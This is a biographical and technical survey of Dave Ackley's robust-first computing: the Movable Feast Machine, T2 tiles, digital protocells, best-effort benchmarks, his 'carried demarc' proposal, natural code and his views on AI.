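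Communication over long distances is slow when processors are linked only to their neighbours. In a square grid of a million processors, a message between opposite corners crosses 1,998 links. A hypercube, a network with many long-distance links, would need at most 20 for about the same number of processors, but its links must get longer as it grows.

What remains is best-effort computing, in which no component guarantees its result and the whole must work despite errors.

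### One event in the Movable Feast Machine

Ackley's own design of this kind is the Movable Feast Machine (MFM), a grid of sites updated locally and at random. It is related to the cellular automaton, a grid in which each site changes its state according to a rule about its neighbours. The MFM has no global clock, which most cellular automata would need because they update every site at once.

The hardware consists of identical tiles, each a small conventional computer that looks after one patch of the grid. A site is either empty or holds an "atom", a string of bits that includes its type. Each tile repeats the same steps:

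1. It picks one of its sites at random.
2. If the surrounding neighbourhood includes sites it shares with adjacent tiles, it locks them so that no other event can change them at the same time.
3. It looks up the type of the atom at the centre and runs the rule for that type.
4. The rule reads and rewrites the neighbourhood, called the event window, which holds a few thousand bits.
5. The tile sends any changes at the edges to its neighbours and starts again.

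Within one event, the program runs one instruction after another. But it can't read anything outside the window, and the window's contents may have changed by its next event. No site or tile has access to the whole grid.

A regulator called DReg shows how simple rules can still produce stable results. In the version that Ackley presented in 2011, a DReg atom looks at one neighbouring site, chosen at random, and then drifts on:

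| What the DReg finds | What it may do | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| An empty site | Create another DReg | 1 in 1,000 |
| An empty site | Otherwise, create a "Stem" atom | 1 in 200 |
| Another DReg | Erase it | 1 in 10 |
| Anything else | Erase it | 1 in 100 |

Let e, d and s be the fractions of sites that are empty, hold a DReg and hold a Stem. If the atoms mix well, creation and erasure balance when e/1,000 = d/10 and e/200 ≈ s/100. There is then one DReg for every 100 empty sites and one Stem for every two, so the grid settles at about 66% empty, 33% Stem and under 1% DReg. If a fault wipes out half the Stems, DRegs encounter more empty sites and fewer Stems, and the population recovers even though nothing in the machine counts the atoms or stores a target.

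### What the simulated machines could do

Ackley and his colleagues tested the idea mainly in simulation. *A Movable Architecture for Robust Spatial Computing* (Ackley, Cannon and Williams, 2013) presented data on self-repairing wires and on membrane rings that separate one region from another. An early example, the Demon Horde Sort, moves numbers from the right side of the grid to the left. Each sorter atom stores the last number it moved. When it moves the next number, it compares the two and also tries to shift the new one up or down, so small numbers gradually collect at one edge and large ones at the other. A DReg keeps the number of sorters steady.

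The output is never guaranteed to be in order, although it generally improves if the channel is longer relative to its width. Ackley says strict correctness is not well defined here, because new numbers keep arriving unpredictably. That is fair for an endless stream, but a bank sorting its accounts needs the exact answer.

The clearest test of self-repair used a data switch, which sends packets of data to one of four exits. It grew from a single atom across four simulated tiles. The program measured time in average events per site:

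- **1,000 events:** the switch had built itself but had a backlog of packets.
- **2,000 events:** it was running smoothly.
- **2,500 events:** Ackley reset three of the four tiles, which destroyed most of it.
- **3,000 events:** it was almost whole again.

An ordinary program would not normally survive losing three quarters of its memory, but Ackley calls the switch a toy, and the damage was a clean reset that left one tile intact. An attacker who could insert atoms would be a different problem, and the attack would be easy to write. Ackley's own "fork bomb" has a single line of working code, which copies the atom onto a neighbouring site, whatever is already there, until copies fill the space.

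By the time of the 2011 paper, critics had raised practical objections about the cost of the hardware and the difficulty of programming it. Each program on the MFM has to survive errors itself, whereas programs on a conventional computer can rely on engineers having made the hardware reliable. High Scalability's *Pursue robust indefinite scalability with the Movable Feast Machine* welcomed the idea, but its writer did not know how anyone would program such a machine to solve real problems. Ackley and Cannon answered the charge that it would be too painful to program with "You might well be right. Let's find out."

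Some existing systems take a middle way, trading some efficiency for robustness. The Future of Coding podcast episode *Beyond Efficiency by Dave Ackley* brought up examples such as RAID, which spreads data redundantly over several disks. A program can use them as one dependable disk and needs no repair code of its own. Ackley accepts that such methods work in data centres but says they rarely reach ordinary computers. Regulators and membranes could play a similar role in the MFM if programmers can reuse them, but they would reduce the work of handling faults without eliminating it, because no layer can be perfectly reliable.

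### Retirement, the T2 tiles and digital protocells

Ackley retired in 2018 and founded the Living Computation Foundation, which supports science and engineering on the connections between life and computing. He also turned to building a physical Movable Feast Machine in the T2 Tile Project. A T2 tile is a small computer that joins identical neighbours on its sides to form the machine. A predecessor, the Illuminato X Machina tile, had an older ARM processor and was on sale briefly in 2009. *Why we might transform computers into “tiles”* (Hurst, 2021) presented the T2 as an alternative to the centralized computing of the big technology companies.

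The design has no global addresses or common start-up, so a tile can be added without numbering it or restarting the others. The new tile runs the same control program as its neighbours and adds its patch to the grid, and existing software can then spread into it. When a tile fails, its patch is lost, and whatever was there has to grow back from the neighbouring tiles, as the simulated switch did. The design needs only conventional electronics, so the main uncertainty is whether useful software can keep running on it.

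That software has its own languages. ULAM, which Ackley and his collaborators began developing around 2014, looks much like an ordinary object-oriented language, but each program describes what one type of atom does in one event. SPLAT, short for "Spatial Programming Language, ASCII Text", extends ULAM with rules written as small pictures. When the atoms around a site match one pattern, the program replaces them with another.

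Ackley used SPLAT to build digital protocells, software structures with a membrane that maintains itself on the grid and encloses other computation. A moving object larger than the event window is hard to make because no single event can access all of it. *Digital protocells with dynamic size, position, and topology* (Ackley, 2018) introduced C211, a protocell that could change its size and shape, move, split in two and fuse with another. C211 has a membrane two layers thick around a loose "cytoplasm", whose atoms coordinate by gossip, each passing information to those nearby.

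The membrane atoms store no information about the cell. Each one responds only to its surroundings, so a replacement atom in the same place can take over without a record of what happened before. This makes the membrane easier to repair and leaves most of each atom's bits free for later uses, but it only partly isolates the cell's contents. A successor, C212, followed the same year, and Ackley and Elena S. Ackley developed ways to track the life histories of such cells.

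Ackley developed a self-replicating cell that passes on its program when it splits, so that it can spread useful work over new tiles. He presented *A robust programmable replicator for an indefinitely scalable machine* at the 2023 artificial life conference. Replication also makes a program more robust, because a program with copies on many tiles can continue after losing some of them, and the remaining copies can refill the empty space.

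The status of the T2 Tile Project as of 2026 is unclear. Ackley still describes himself as working on robust-first and best-effort computing, but his web page does not mention the tiles. The machine has no established practical application, 17 years after he first demonstrated a grid of processors.

### Best effort on conventional computers

Other researchers have measured what best-effort methods can do on existing hardware. In a conventional parallel program, all the processors usually wait for the slowest one before starting the next step. The larger the machine, the more likely at least one processor is to be late. In *Best-Effort Communication Improves Performance and Scales Robustly on Conventional Hardware*, Moreno and Ofria (2022) let each process continue without waiting, using whatever messages had arrived, even if others were late or missing.

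They tested a simulation of evolving digital cells, which needs a lot of computation, and graph colouring, which needs a lot of communication because each point on a grid must find a colour different from its neighbours'. On a university computer cluster with 64 processes, the evolution program ran 2.1 times as fast with best-effort communication as with full synchronization, and graph colouring ran 7.8 times as fast.

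Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Verify*, reported benchmarks of the same two tasks in August 2026. The amount of work per process stayed the same, so a perfect system would have kept all its speed as it grew from one process to 64:

| Task | Speed kept with synchronization | Speed kept with best effort | Speedup at 64 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital evolution | 47% | 92% | 2.1 times |
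| Graph colouring | 5% | 64% | 12.5 times |

Best-effort graph colouring also left 73% fewer errors, so in this case the extra speed did not reduce quality. The two papers share authors and software and used the same university's computers, so the second is more a repeat than an independent confirmation.

Both also report on a run of 256 processes that included a faulty computer. That computer caused extreme delays for its own processes and those they interacted with, but typical performance elsewhere hardly changed. This supports Ackley's claim that a best-effort system can contain a local failure instead of stopping entirely.

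The experiments tested only part of his architecture, though. They allowed messages to arrive late or not at all, but assumed that any message that did arrive was intact, and the processors did arithmetic reliably. They also used tasks in which a late message does little harm, and ran 256 processes, which is far from unlimited size.

Moreno and colleagues came closer to Ackley's conditions with an AI chip made by Cerebras, which has about 880,000 processors that communicate directly only with their neighbours. After February 26, 2026, part of one row began corrupting data as it left the chip. About 5% of the 32-bit words from that region had errors, which damaged 0.03% of the digital genomes they collected. Their method of reconstructing family trees from scattered samples could tolerate the loss, and they kept using the chip for another two months. The simulation on the chip was unaffected,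 so this tested robust record-keeping rather than computing with faulty processors.

They also found drawbacks. A best-effort program may give a different result each time it runs, which makes experiments hard to repeat, and uneven timing can distort the outcome. On the Cerebras chip, family lines tended to travel from bottom to top because migration was slightly faster in that direction, a bias that measuring speed alone would not have revealed.

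Moreno and colleagues call Ackley's work a particularly ambitious exploration of computing beyond determinism. Ackley built special hardware for it, but they think researchers should instead adapt best-effort methods to machines designed for AI, which they expect to be the most powerful for the foreseeable future.

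## Public views on AI, language and personal machines, 2016 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, Ackley's former adviser, and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024. On the morning of the announcement, Ackley found an interview request from the *New York Times* in his e-mail and wondered if it was spam. He looked up the news and was thrilled for Hinton, then saw what the prize was for. He told the University of New Mexico that he remembered thinking, "Holy crap! It's the Boltzmann Machine." He joked that computer science did not exist when Alfred Nobel "was inventing dynamite and feeling guilty about it".

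The same interview contains his clearest public statement about modern AI. He said that to many people who worked in the field in the 1980s, ChatGPT and the rest of modern AI are "the unbelievable grand success of the brain-like approach". He meant neural networks, whose supporters had a long argument with the majority of AI researchers at the time, who wrote out knowledge by hand as symbols and rules.

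He is right about who won, although today's systems owe little directly to the machine he programmed. Even Hinton is perhaps better known for his work on gradient descent, as Fortune's *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield win Nobel Prize for physics* (2024) notes. This method trains many-layered networks by adjusting their weights in small steps to reduce error.

Ackley's remark was about a technical success, and he did not say whether it is good for society. Hinton has been much more outspoken. He resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, according to Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*. Ackley's published warnings mostly concern ordinary computers and who controls them.

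### Computers as part of the body

In 2016 Ackley proposed that law and custom should treat the computers a person carries as part of that person's body. He considers the idea of "cyberspace" dangerous because it suggests that computers are somewhere else, when phones, cameras and household devices are in the same room as their users. He argues that people surrounded by such machines need some that are "beholden to none but us". He called these the microcomputome, after the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the human body.

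If the law accepted this, a company that secretly changed the software on someone's phone would be doing something closer to interfering with their body than to servicing a product.

The practical part of the proposal borrows a term from network wiring, where a demarcation point, or "demarc", is the place where the provider's network ends and the customer's begins. In a house it is usually a box mounted on the building (McLaughlin, 2013). In *The Carried Network Demarc*, a short paper for the 2016 artificial life conference in Cancún, Ackley (2016) proposed a demarc that people carry with them, so that the boundary of their own network would move with them. Many fitness watches, for example, send their wearer's heart rate to the manufacturer, which can also send updates that change how the watch works. With a carried demarc, both the data and the updates would have to cross a boundary that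 the wearer controls.

One objection is that a new legal status does not make a device secure. In *The Internet of Bodies*, a law review article, Matwyshyn expects connected devices in and on the body to have the same kinds of security flaws as other connected devices. She was not replying to Ackley, and part of her argument supports his position. She expects courts and legislators to make companies liable for some of these flaws because they can injure people directly.

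A carried demarc also cannot control what happens on the other side. Other people's cameras would still record its owner, and much computing, including use of the strongest AI models, happens on company servers. The owner could decide what to send, but not what the company does with it. A machine that only its owner controls would also help an owner who wanted to harm someone.

It is also unclear what would make a machine loyal. Ackley gave his fullest answer in *The Path to Best Effort* (2018), which describes two fictional products. The first is a toy from 2032 that learns from how a child rocks or shakes it. After a week or two it recognizes that child's hand, and if anyone else picks it up, it complains, then shuts down. It keeps no backup, so it loses everything it has learned if the battery runs flat. The second, from 2035, is a pendant for adults that stores passwords and decides which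 messages are urgent. The owner has to wear it for about a week before it will accept a password. It can operate a phone but always treats it as untrusted.

In the story, Ackley bases this loyalty on "shared fate". Microbes help defend the human body because they die if it dies, and the toy and the pendant likewise depend on their owners for power. The analogy is weak. Evolution gave microbes a stake in their own survival, but a device has only the stake its designers build in, so its loyalty would still depend on the company that made it.

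Researchers in the story also manage to copy the toy's memory, although the copy is of limited use without the child's own movements, and they assume a physical attack on the pendant would work too. The narrator concedes that a product costs more to buy and is hard to justify to investors if it earns its maker nothing after the sale. This may be the most serious obstacle, since many companies now make money from a device long after they sell it.

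Ackley returned to the subject in July 2022 in the podcast episode "Agency IoT Loyalty", where he and Littman asked how to turn computing away from centralization. The episode's picture shows Ackley's old smart-light controller working without internet access.

### Language as code

Ackley also holds that people are machines themselves, and that they program one another whenever they talk. He had been trying to get this idea across since at least 2004. Wilson and Ackley (2024), in *Dialogues on Natural Code*, present it as a conversation in which Lu Wilson, a programmer in London, questions him and often disagrees. Wilson and Ackley had a slot for it on October 23, 2024, at a programming languages conference in Pasadena, California, and Wilson gave the talk. The argument has four steps:

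1. A machine is any arrangement of matter, with a supply of energy, that can do something. People are machines by this definition.
2. There are two ways to get something built: do the work directly, or send instructions to a programmable machine.
3. The programmable machine can be a person. Asking a friend to build a fire while you gather food is a way of sending them a short program.
4. Human language is therefore code, and so are gestures and grunts that make something happen.

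Wilson and Ackley call this natural code. Wilson once taught young children who struggled to communicate. They first learned to get a biscuit by pointing at it, and later by handing over a picture of one. Unlike pointing, the picture works even when the biscuit is in another room. Ackley compares the picture to a pointer in a computer program, which refers to something stored elsewhere. Children often moved on to saying the word when finding the right picture became a chore.

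A computer usually does the same thing every time it runs a program, while a person given an instruction may misunderstand, refuse or do something else. Ackley replies that computers are not perfectly predictable either, since cosmic rays can flip bits. Wilson adds that network requests fail so often that programmers routinely write code to retry them. Ackley says that even an instruction with a 51% chance of working and a 49% chance of failing may be worth sending repeatedly for the 2% edge.

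This holds if a failure does no more harm than a success does good, and if one attempt does not affect the next. Then 100 attempts would produce about two more successes than failures. But someone who has refused a request nine times will probably be influenced by those refusals the tenth time. Ackley made a similar point in "Beyond efficiency", which showed that repeating a faulty comparison helps much less when the errors are related.

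Natural code is meant to let people debug their communication as programmers debug software. Wilson's colleagues had trouble hearing one another on video calls, and new microphones and software did not solve the problem. Written guidelines, which included not talking over one another, improved the meetings. Wilson counts these guidelines as natural code, but many offices have written similar rules without thinking of them as code, so the example does not show that the idea adds anything.

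Ackley's SelfImage diagram divides any person or machine into four processes: taking in influences from the surroundings, acting on the surroundings, changing internal state over time, and judging how desirable a situation is. The last does much the same job as the evaluation network in evolutionary reinforcement learning.

Wilson objected that the diagram looked like an ordinary psychological model and that "you could put anything in there". Ackley answered that it covers both people and other machines, and that its terms are easier to turn into something an engineer could build. He wants it to be general, and says a good interface should be obvious and teach nothing new. The diagram is a convenient vocabulary, but because it fits every possible mind, it can't show which account of a particular mind is right.

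### Is natural code cold?

The idea at first seemed cold and "almost psychopathic" to Wilson, because it made all conversation sound like manipulation. People also talk to share feelings, tell jokes or be heard. The paper's most critical reviewer complained of its "technocratic undertones" and of a tendency in the tech world to treat every problem as technological. Reviewers also worried that people could misuse natural code.

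Wilson and Ackley added a long discussion of these points to the paper. In TodePond's *Dialogues on natural code*, a blog post about the publication, Wilson thanked the critical reviewer for making it much better. Their replies were roughly as follows:

- **Technocracy:** They use "technology" in a broad sense that includes how people talk and behave. They think that people should expect less from gadgets, and that climate change, for instance, calls mainly for changes in behaviour.
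- **Manipulation:** The aim is for people to understand each other and find arrangements that suit both sides. Sending code "to make money" is different from sending it "to help society", and telling them apart takes judgment that goes beyond technology.
- **Misuse:** Swindlers and people who spread misinformation already use language in this way. Naming what they do makes it easier to challenge.

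The reply on technocracy shows that Wilson and Ackley are not promoting technical fixes for social problems. But the reviewer also objected that they reduced every human interaction to a kind of programming, and a broader definition of technology does not answer that objection.

The reply on manipulation is weaker. An honest request and a confidence trick are both code that gets someone to act, so the theory needs ideas from outside programming, such as honesty and consent, to tell them apart. "Debugging" has a similar problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as a bug. A manager may see an employee's refusal to work at the weekend as a failed instruction, while the employee considers it a reasonable answer. Programmers can settle such questions by referring to the program's purpose, but no one else gets to specify a person's purpose.

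Wilson is not fully persuaded either and says near the end, "I still think it seems cold." By then Ackley has narrowed his claim, saying that natural code is one of many ways to describe people and that readers may treat it as a metaphor if they need to. The narrower claim is easier to defend and leaves room for everything Wilson thought was missing.

Ackley believes that people will eventually reach a unified understanding of life and computation. In *Life and Computation*, a commentary for the Santa Fe Institute, he looks back at a dispute about cellular automata. In 1986 Christopher Langton made a conjecture about lambda, a number that describes an automaton's rules, and two years later Norman Packard published an example that supported it. In 1993 Melanie Mitchell and two colleagues could not reproduce Packard's detailed results. Ackley calls this science "working as designed" and still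 considers Packard's contribution key. Packard's claim was specific enough for others to test, but natural code has not yet produced one like it.

### The Computing Up podcast

Ackley has discussed AI most often on Computing Up, the podcast about "computation writ large" that he and Michael Littman have run since 2017. An early episode, which AIhub shared in April 2019 (*Computing up*, 2019), was about Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argued that general methods that can use ever more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Ackley and Littman also discussed a reply by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who pointed out that designing the successful systems still takes a lot of human ingenuity.

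Play Podcasts' *Computing Up* describes many later episodes that deal with AI, including these:

| Date | Guest | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Emma Brunskill and Phil Thomas | Safety and fairness in machine learning |
| October 2020 | None | The reward function and its consequences for AI and society |
| April 2022 | Andrew Critch | Existential risks and opportunities of AI |
| May 2022 | Ellie Pavlick | Large language models and how much to fear them |
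| October 2023 | Oren Etzioni | AI hype, alignment and existential risk |
| December 2023 | Rich Sutton | Reinforcement learning and a hopeful view of AI |
| November 2025 | Ben Kuipers | Older symbolic AI, and ethics and trust in society |

The conversation with Kuipers was still the latest on the list in May 2026. In July 2025 the podcast released a conversation with the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, recorded 11 months earlier, about efficiency, resilience and robustness in computing and society. "Beyond efficiency" covers a similar subject, but Vardi came to it partly through the COVID-19 pandemic and the Boeing 737 Max.

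The opinions of Littman and the guests are not evidence of Ackley's. Littman argued in Amii's *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025) that people, not programs, are in charge. According to the description of a March 2021 episode, Ackley was "glum about technology" and worried about the effects of computer science and the prospects for truth in society. According to the description of a June 2023 episode, he wanted to blame everything on AI, apparently as a joke about why he and Littman had been away.

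### Statements on AI risk

Ackley has published very little of his own about AI risk, and no detailed position on AI regulation or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. His most direct remark on human extinction is a passing one in his story *The Path to Best Effort*. The narrator, writing in 2039, recalls that people in the 2010s worried about a "super genius AI" wiping out humanity, but says that by 2025 "we'd be lucky to get that far".

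In the story, ordinary machines cause the disaster. Attackers use software updates to take over empty, partly automated cars, which kill hundreds of people leaving a football game. The following year, hacked electricity meters switch on and off in unison and black out much of North America. A war follows, and 130 million people die by the end of the year. The survivors ban new devices that can update their software without a physical action by the user, and make manufacturers liable for faulty programs.

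These are claims about computer security. Attackers control the cars and meters, and no machine in the disaster develops goals of its own. Requiring the owner to press a button before each update would stop many hijackings, but it would do little about an AI system that the owner had willingly installed and that then pursued the wrong goal. Ackley's complaint that modern computers are "frighteningly insecure" is also about bugs and criminals. He wrote the story four years before ChatGPT came out, so it is weak evidence of how he would rank the two dangers now.
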